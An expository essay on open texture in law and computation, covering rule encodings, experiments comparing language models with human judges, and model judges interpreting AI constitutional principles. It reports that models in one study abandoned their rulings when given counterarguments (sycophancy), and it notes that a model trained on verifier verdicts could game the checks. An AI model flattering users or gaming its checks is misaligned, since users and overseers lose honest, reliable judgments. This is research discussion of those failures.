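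This chain of definitions ends in terms that the act does not define, and some of them are vague, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that a vague condition was met and included the assumption in its answer, so it would conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The group treated ministerial discretion similarly. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the group wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another that also required the Secretary of State to have decided to allow the longer one. In both cases the program identifies the judgment an official has to make but does not help the official make it.

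The group built other judgments into the program itself, where a user would not see them. Parliament did not specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The wording of the act suggests the moment of birth, but nobody is likely to know the exact time, so the group used the date someone found the child.

The same section caused a harder problem. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualified, so it treats the contrary as shown and denies the child citizenship. Sergot and colleagues recognised that this was the opposite of the act's purpose, and rewrote the rule to exclude a child only after someone had identified both parents and established that neither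 qualified. They could see the mistake because they already understood what the section was for, which is the kind of unnoticed understanding that Fuller thought lay behind easy cases.

Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they expected, and could usually tell which meaning the drafters intended. This supports Hart's view that much of the law has a settled core. But they had picked an act that suited the method, and said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general.

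*Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) uses Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to illustrate two ways a programmer can deal with a vague term. The programmer can have the official at the gate decide whether something is a vehicle and enter the answer. Or the programmer can add a rule that bicycles are vehicles, so that the official only has to report that it is a bicycle. The second method transfers the power to interpret the law from the official to the programmer, who doesn't see the individual case. An official working from the original rule could easily let in a small boy with the bicycle he got for Christmas. Once the programmer's rule is in the system, the official can do so only if somebody has also built in a way to make exceptions.

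Later researchers let a program hold conflicting interpretations and compare the arguments for them. In Janeček and Sartor's example, an argument from ordinary language supports keeping the boy out, and an argument from the rule's purpose supports letting him in. The second wins because the model ranks it higher. Somebody still has to decide that ranking, and lawyers disagree about it.

### Gardner's test for hard questions

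Anne Gardner, a researcher at Stanford, wanted a program to recognise for itself which legal questions it could resolve and which ones competent lawyers could argue either way (Gardner 1983, *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*). Her 1987 book, *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, describes the finished program, which worked on examination problems about offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines whether two people have made a deal. Evens (1989) noted in a review of the book that this area depends more on cases than on statutes, which makes its problems "rule-guided but not rule-governed".

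A typical problem was an exchange of telegrams between a buyer and a seller. The program received the facts as logical formulas and followed the parties through a network of legal stages, from no relationship to a pending offer to a contract. If-then rules defined an offer and an acceptance, but the definitions contained words that the law leaves undefined. To handle these words, Gardner drew on Hart's idea that a case is plain when people generally agree on how to apply the word. The program first looked for an answer in its everyday knowledge, then compared the facts with stored examples, which were typical fact patterns and not actual precedents. If everyday knowledge gave an answer and no example contradicted it, the program treated the question as easy. If it found no answer, or examples on both sides, it treated the question as hard and worked out the consequences of each answer without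 choosing between them.

Gardner's program made more ambitious use of Hart than the Nationality Act program did. Its obvious weakness was that it could classify a hard question as easy if nobody had stored the example that made it hard. It would have treated Fuller's memorial truck as an ordinary vehicle unless Gardner had already thought of war memorials. Human lawyers also miss arguments they have never come across, but they can sometimes tell that a result is absurd without having seen a similar case.

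### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much depends on who writes the code, using speed limits, which seem to leave no room for interpretation. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third received a detailed specification that had been through legal review.

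For the same drive, the number of tickets ranged from zero to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued far more tickets than programs written to follow its intent. The specification reduced the differences between programmers but did not remove them.

The programmers had the same figures for the car's speed and the speed limit, but they still had to decide how far over the limit a driver must go to commit a violation, and when one violation ends and the next begins. With a reading every second, a driver who stays slightly over the limit for ten minutes could be counted as committing one violation or six hundred. Police officers rarely had to think about this, because they saw only a few moments of anyone's journey and could let small excesses go, but every programmer working with constant measurements had to settle it.

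Some of the spread comes from the experiment's design, since two of the groups had different instructions and none of the programmers had legal training. The third group is therefore the most informative. Its programs agreed more closely because the people who wrote the specification had already made many of the choices, as one would expect from Coan and Surden's "conservation of judgment".

### Where legislators allow full automation

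Harry Surden argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), before his work with Coan, that legal indeterminacy is a weaker objection to automation than many critics supposed. Some areas of law, and some questions within otherwise difficult areas, produce outcomes that hardly anyone disputes, and a designer can confine the computer to those. The Nationality Act project fits this advice well. The speed-limit experiment complicates it, because a rule that seems determinate when police officers enforce it may become much less so when a machine does.

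Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, proposes using the wording of the law to identify areas of law suitable for algorithms. He argues that legislators use indeterminate terms deliberately, so that whoever applies the law must make a value judgment about the individual case, and that these terms therefore show where a human should decide, however capable machines become. The argument works well for "good character" but less well for "vehicle", which requires no value judgment but can still be unclear when someone builds a new kind of delivery robot.

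Germany set a similar limit in section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act. The section took effect on 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. It allows an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), according to the text as of April 2026 in Lexmea's online edition of the act, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. In German law, an authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the legal conditions for acting are met. It has a margin of judgment when courts defer to its assessment of whether those conditions are met, which they do only in a limited class of cases, such as the marking of an examination.

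Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets regional broadcasters fully automate notices about the broadcasting fee, again only where there is no discretion or margin of judgment. The fee is largely a flat charge on households, so most notices require little more than an address and a payment record.

Section 35a roughly, but not exactly, follows Hart's line between core and penumbra. German courts normally review an authority's reading of an unclear term in full because they hold that the term has one correct meaning, a view closer to Dworkin's than to Hart's. A word can therefore be open-textured without giving the authority any margin of judgment. If the park rule were German law, and another provision permitted automation, section 35a might allow a machine to decide whether a delivery robot is a vehicle, even though Hart would say that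 the decision involves a choice.

Even a decision with no discretion can go wrong when a case has a feature the form did not ask about. A bill published by the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied section 35a and added a safeguard against this. Under the bill, an authority that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss. Somebody at the authority therefore has to read what people report.

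### Attempts to measure open texture

Anyone who wants to keep doubtful terms out of a program has to find them first. To test how well people can do this, Clement Guitton and colleagues asked 26 participants to mark the open-textured words in legal texts (*The challenge of open-texture in law*, 2024). Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on about half the words by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means they agreed on about 85 per cent. Four annotators did about as well as a group of 24 when they only had to flag the clauses that contained open texture.

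A year later the task looked harder. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, had two language models look for open-textured terms in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, and asked 12 annotators to assess the results. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.84 and Llama 2 scored 0.67 on the F1 measure, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every relevant term and flags nothing else. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better. But Guitton and colleagues also found low agreement between annotators, as earlier research had. If people disagree about which terms are open-textured, a model's score depends partly on whom the researchers asked.

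The 2024 paper suggests one reason people might disagree. It treats open texture as the product of three forces: the words themselves, the resources someone uses to challenge their meaning, and the merit of the challenge. On that account, a word may look settled for years until somebody has enough at stake to dispute it, so annotators can't mark all such words in advance.

### Language models combined with formal rules

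Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to produce legislation in a form that computers can run. Soni and Kennedy (2025) suggest in *Rules as Code and Large Language Models* that this could resolve open texture, since Hart attributed it to natural language. The Nationality Act program is evidence against this, because "good character" was just as vague in Prolog as in English. A programmer can make such a term precise only by choosing a definition, which is the formalist method that Hart criticised.

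Soni and Kennedy's argument is stronger on scale, because modern states have far too much law to translate by hand and language models might translate much of it. They describe a 2023 trial in which participants compared encodings of legal rules by a model and by people, without knowing which was which. For simple rules, 78 per cent preferred the model's version, but only 37.5 per cent did for hard ones, where the model left out important elements or added its own assumptions.

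More capable models could also make translating law into code seem pointless, since they can read the statute directly. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, give a reason to keep writing rules as code for at least some tasks. They tested six recent models on the *Bluebook*, the American manual of legal citation, whose 500-odd pages of rules leave very little to judgment. The models produced a fully correct citation 42.6 per cent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 51.3 per cent. Giving the models the rules raised accuracy only to 63.1 per cent. The best results, up to 85.5 per cent, came from a system in which a model picked out the parts of the citation and a conventional program arranged them. The scoring was strict, with a misplaced italic counting as an error, and the main tests ran the models without extended reasoning. Still, the results suggest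 that a model able to argue about a rule's purpose may be unreliable at applying rules that require little judgment.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a similar division of labour for law in general. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. In Catala, a programmer writes a general rule together with its exceptions. If one exception applies, it determines the result. If two apply at once, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. A small separate program, the verifier, would then check the translation for conflicts and gaps. It would also test whether stated conditions hold for every possible input, for example that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it.

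For settled rules, the proposal offers proof that the answer follows from the rules as encoded. Heydari and Leowald's example is the German law on deadlines. A one-month period that starts from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day falls on a weekend or public holiday. Working out the date requires no judgment, but a lawyer who gets it wrong may lose the case.

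Heydari and Leowald offer a weaker guarantee for the penumbra. Under the US Constitution, for example, Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between the states, and courts consider several factors, including whether the activity is economic. The language model would give an answer and a reason for each factor. The verifier would confirm that the model had addressed every factor in the right order and that its conclusion followed from its answers. It would not check whether the activity is economic, which Heydari and Leowald accept is "a judgment that no formal system can supply". They want the system to show where such questions arise and leave them to people.

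Designing the structure that the verifier enforces also takes some judgment. In Heydari and Leowald's version of the test, a law that regulates non-economic activity fails regardless of the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court expressly declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. A verifier built to this design would reject an argument that the Court had left open and report an error of form.

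Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that, more generally, a verifier will confirm the results of a wrongly encoded rule. They suggest testing each encoding against worked examples from legal commentaries and having experts compare it with the statute. They also want to train the language model on the verifier's verdicts, which they regard as a reward that the model cannot game. That claim is too strong, because a model could learn to produce encodings that pass every check and still misstate the law. Their proposal is a design that they have not yet tested against other systems.

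Heydari and Leowald's boldest claim is that the penumbra will shrink as courts decide more cases. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because the danger its speed poses to walkers matters more than its recreational use. A later court that faces a motorised scooter with the same features must follow that ranking of reasons. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has yet weighed, so the question stays open until one does. This is a plausible account of how precedent can settle a question, but someone still has to decide whether the scooter is dangerous in the same way as the moped. Higher courts can also reopen what seemed settled, as happened in a case that Heydari and Leowald cite. An American appeals court held that a dredge was not a "vessel" because it thought an earlier decision about a construction platform had settled the question. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed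 the appeals court and held that the dredge was a vessel.

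## Experiments on how language models interpret rules

Researchers can give a language model the same case file as a judge and compare the decisions. They can also reword the question, or put it to a different model, and see whether the outcome changes.

### Two cases first given to federal judges

In the first of two such comparisons, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The case is based on a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experiment has four versions, which vary whether the defendant seems sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Of these two factors,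 only precedent should affect the result.

The judges' decisions varied with sympathy but not with precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, as was true of law students who took the same test. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a judge, without success, and concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge". The sample of judges was small, with 31 spread over four versions, or about eight for each.

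For their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide it. A driver has injured a friend who was riding in the car. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both friends live in the other state, and a court in a third state must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court follows a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. A South Dakota court follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which would ordinarily be the state where both friends live. The experiment also varied whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic.

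GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Klerman and Spamann reported that the judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Those figures fit an overall rate of 52 per cent only if the judges applying the standard scored far below 50 per cent, but GPT-5's lead is large either way. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges this time, so the two experiments differ in what they show about how human judges go wrong.

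A score of 100 per cent requires an answer key. Under Wyoming's rule the correct answer is clear, because nobody disputes where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard the judge must weigh connections, so the key records how the researchers think the weighing should come out. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it gives. The experiment therefore mainly tests the core of the law. Hart's view implies that no answer key exists for the penumbra, while Dworkin's implies that one could be written only by Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge.

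Even when a case falls in the core of a rule, departing from the rule need not be a mistake. A judge who released Fuller's dozing railway passenger would be marked wrong on a test like this. In the first paper, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025). *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that Posner returned to the point in a lecture in April 2026. He asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, and said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This defence doesn't cover a judge who is swayed by how likeable the war crimes defendant is. The experimenters made the defendant likeable in ways that had no bearing on the appeal, so that judge isn't correcting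 a harsh rule.

The benchmark *JusticeAxis* (2026) tries to distinguish good judgment from rigid application of rules and from discretion with no legal basis. It matches each of a model's decisions to the nearest of three reference answers: preferred, rigid or ungrounded. GPT-5.6 came closest to the preferred answer in 94 per cent of cases, the rigid one in 5 per cent and the ungrounded one in 1 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 84, 12 and 4 per cent. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B came closest to the ungrounded answer in 45 per cent of cases and to the preferred one in 34 per cent. The stronger models did not fail often, but when they did they were usually rigid, which fits Posner and Saran's description. This benchmark also depends on somebody having written the preferred answer.

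### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges have consulted language models about real cases. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether a man who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping" within the meaning of an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word and described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He found the answers helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what "physically restrained" means and discussed how their answers varied.

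A textualist judge wants to know how people ordinarily use a word, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* describes, then rejects, the hope that a model can supply empirical evidence of meaning and leave less to the judge's own choice. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford says it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English", because that ignores how developers train and tune them to produce certain kinds of answers.

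In *Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 critique in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein tested how stable such answers are. They took their examples from the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whom they regard as the most careful supporters of the method. One example concerns the Famiglios, whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

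Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model gave "second" more than a hundred times the probability of "first" as the next word in its answer. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to a later version of the model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the answer began. When the model was completing "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but when it was completing "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". Grimmelmann and colleagues also turned the question into multiple choice, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 were more likely to choose option A, whichever filing it was.

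These are old models, and measuring the probability of a single word leaves out the long reasoning that current models do before answering. The sensitivity to option A, in particular, may not appear in newer models. Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that a method can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, as a large and rigorous survey would if it asked breakfast-cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun. Better models would not remove this objection, because someone would still have to show that a model's preference for a word corresponds to what speakers of the language would understand by it.

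### When someone argues back

Coan and Surden's 2024 simulation tested a different kind of instability. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide two questions the Court had recently faced, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. They put each question in four ways. One version specified no method. The others asked the model to decide as a liberal who reads the Constitution as a living document, as an originalist who follows the meaning the text had for the public when it was adopted, or as an originalist who thinks this meaning is often indeterminate and uses precedent and moral reasoning to fill the gap.

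The two models agreed with each other on all eight prompts, but their answers varied with the interpretive method they were asked to use. On abortion, both upheld the existing right unless Coan and Surden asked for plain originalism. They also upheld it when the prompt described originalism at greater length and left more room for precedent. When Coan and Surden then supplied standard counterarguments, of a kind that "any first-year law student could formulate", both models reversed themselves in all eight cases.

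They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to say what its user seems to want. Their wording made it more likely, because the abortion prompt listed arguments on only one side and then told the model to "rewrite" its decision, which many people would take as an instruction to change it. They also did not repeat the prompts to see how much chance contributed, and they acknowledge that the experiment was not robust. Sycophancy would still be a problem in a judge, because lawyers are paid to supply counterarguments, and a judge who always agrees with the last speaker is not weighing them.

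*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares how language models and people answer questions that require filling a gap in a legal text. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did, across model families, settings and variations in the prompt. The typical respondent's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. A model's answer was therefore about as good a guide to what people think as one respondent's answer, or slightly better.

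Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises the other study, in which researchers collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on a classic problem in contract law. The problem is whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and the promisor could compensate the other side in full. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent.

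Both models could have understood the law correctly. American contract law generally lets a person break a promise and pay damages, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether this amounts to approval of the breach. The rule's content was clear, but the models differed over what to do with it. Each was very consistent, so running GPT-5 a thousand more times would not have revealed that another model responded differently. A law-following agent built on either model would inherit that model's approach to contracts along with its knowledge of the law.

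### AI constitutions and five model judges

Developers also write rules for models to interpret. An AI constitution is a document of natural-language principles that a developer uses to train and guide a model. In the original method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle picked at random, and revises it. The developer then trains the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and its choices become the reward for further training. If a principle can be read in two ways, the model's reading affects what the next model learns.

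He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out to measure how often that happens. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and reworded each as a rule. For example, "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom" became "Your response must support and encourage freedom". They drew 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat, a public collection. As judges, they used five open-weight models: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. They gave each judge a rule, a request and the chatbot's reply, and had it classify the reply as compliant or not.

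To measure disagreement they used Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. When the only verdicts are yes and no, and *p* is the share of judges who say yes, the formula is:

> H = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)]

If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. If they split four to one, it is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits, which is almost three-quarters of the 1-bit maximum for an even split. A three-to-two split gives 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

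He and colleagues first ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations, and for two of those 20, in more than 85 per cent. One of the two requires the reply, among other things, to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

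They then ran the five most divisive rules on all 5,000 conversations and told the judges how to read them, using 12 interpretive strategies. One called for a narrow reading, which He and colleagues liken to textualism, and one for a broad reading, which they liken to purposivism. The other ten came from canons that American courts use, such as the canon that courts should not add what a text leaves out. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy, but no strategy worked for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only one produced a net gain for the rule about humanity's benefit.

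Without instructions on interpretation, all five model judges leaned towards broad readings. He et al. took the conversations where the narrow and broad strategies led a judge to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict matched the one it gave without guidance. GPT-4o, by contrast, had looked like a strict formalist in the war crimes appeal. The two experiments used different models, but they also used different materials. A principle about benefiting humanity has little literal meaning for a judge to apply strictly, unlike the precedent in the appeal.

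The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model, Qwen2.5, played 12 judges by adopting each strategy in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to bring the judges closer together. One version of the method also rewarded the smaller model for staying close to the original text. He and colleagues again worked on five rules. One said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. Changing it to say that a reply must not "promote or condone" them reduced the judges' average disagreement from 0.265 bits to 0.027. Changing the rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" into one to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm reduced it from 0.413 to 0.033.

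Most of the seven reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The new torture rule is less demanding, however. A reply that explains how to boil an egg neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it clearly passes the new rule but arguably fails the old one. Three of the five revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban in this way. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about whether the rule applies to replies unrelated to torture, rather than what counts as torture. He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments may not be the ones the rule-maker intended.

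Anthropic has since abandoned the list. Its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters. Hart drew a similar contrast between the strict rule against killing and the demand for reasonable care. A model that knows the reason for a principle can use it when the words fit a case badly, but a reason does not settle a conflict between two aims. The figures from He and colleagues are for the old list, so they cannot show whether judges would agree more about the new constitution.

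### Whether disagreement shows that a rule is open

He et al. treat the entropy of a panel of reasonable interpreters as an approximate measure of the ambiguity in the rules. Dworkin would reject this step, since under his right-answer thesis able lawyers can disagree indefinitely about a question that has a correct answer. But the problem doesn't depend on his theory. Suppose a question has an obvious answer, and each of five judges gets it wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. All five will be right in 59 per cent of cases, so the panel will disagree in the other 41 per cent even though the rule is clear.

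The experiment cannot distinguish such slips from defensible readings, because the judges were told to give a verdict and a confidence score without any explanation. A human judge's published dissent would usually show which it was. The rule about universal equality was one of the two most divisive when He and colleagues compared five models, but the most stable of all 56 when they gave a single model different interpretive strategies. The disagreement among the five models therefore does not seem to have come from the choice between textualism and purposivism.

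Agreement between models is no more reliable as a sign that the law is settled. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 agreed on option A in the Famiglio case for no legal reason. In Coan and Surden's simulation, both models held that affirmative action was unconstitutional when asked to apply plain originalism, although scholars have a fairly strong consensus that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows it. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism from their training data. If so, the second model's answer added no evidence to the first's, because both had learned from much the same writing.

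Hart treated general agreement as the mark of a plain case, but he meant agreement among the people who use the words. If models agree with one another more than people do, as *Generative Gap Filling* found, a unanimous panel of models can make a question look settled when the public is divided over it. Singer argued that judges agree because they share habits and political assumptions, and this explanation may fit the models even better.

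The record of past cases can also make the law look more settled than it was. Cor Steging and Tadeusz Zbiegień describe one way this happens in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025). Researchers who train a program to classify cases usually treat each case's final outcome as the correct label. But that outcome may depend on whether the parties settled or somebody appealed. Researchers can estimate what the outcome would have been otherwise, but only with assumptions that nobody can check. Using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Steging and Zbiegień showed that the trained models behaved significantly differently depending on how the labels were constructed.

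Their point concerns what would have happened, not whether the law left the question open. The two often coincide, though, because appeals tend to concern arguable law, as Kress pointed out. If the losing side in the American dredge case had given up after the appeals court's decision, the training data would contain a decision that a dredge is not a vessel, labelled as correct.
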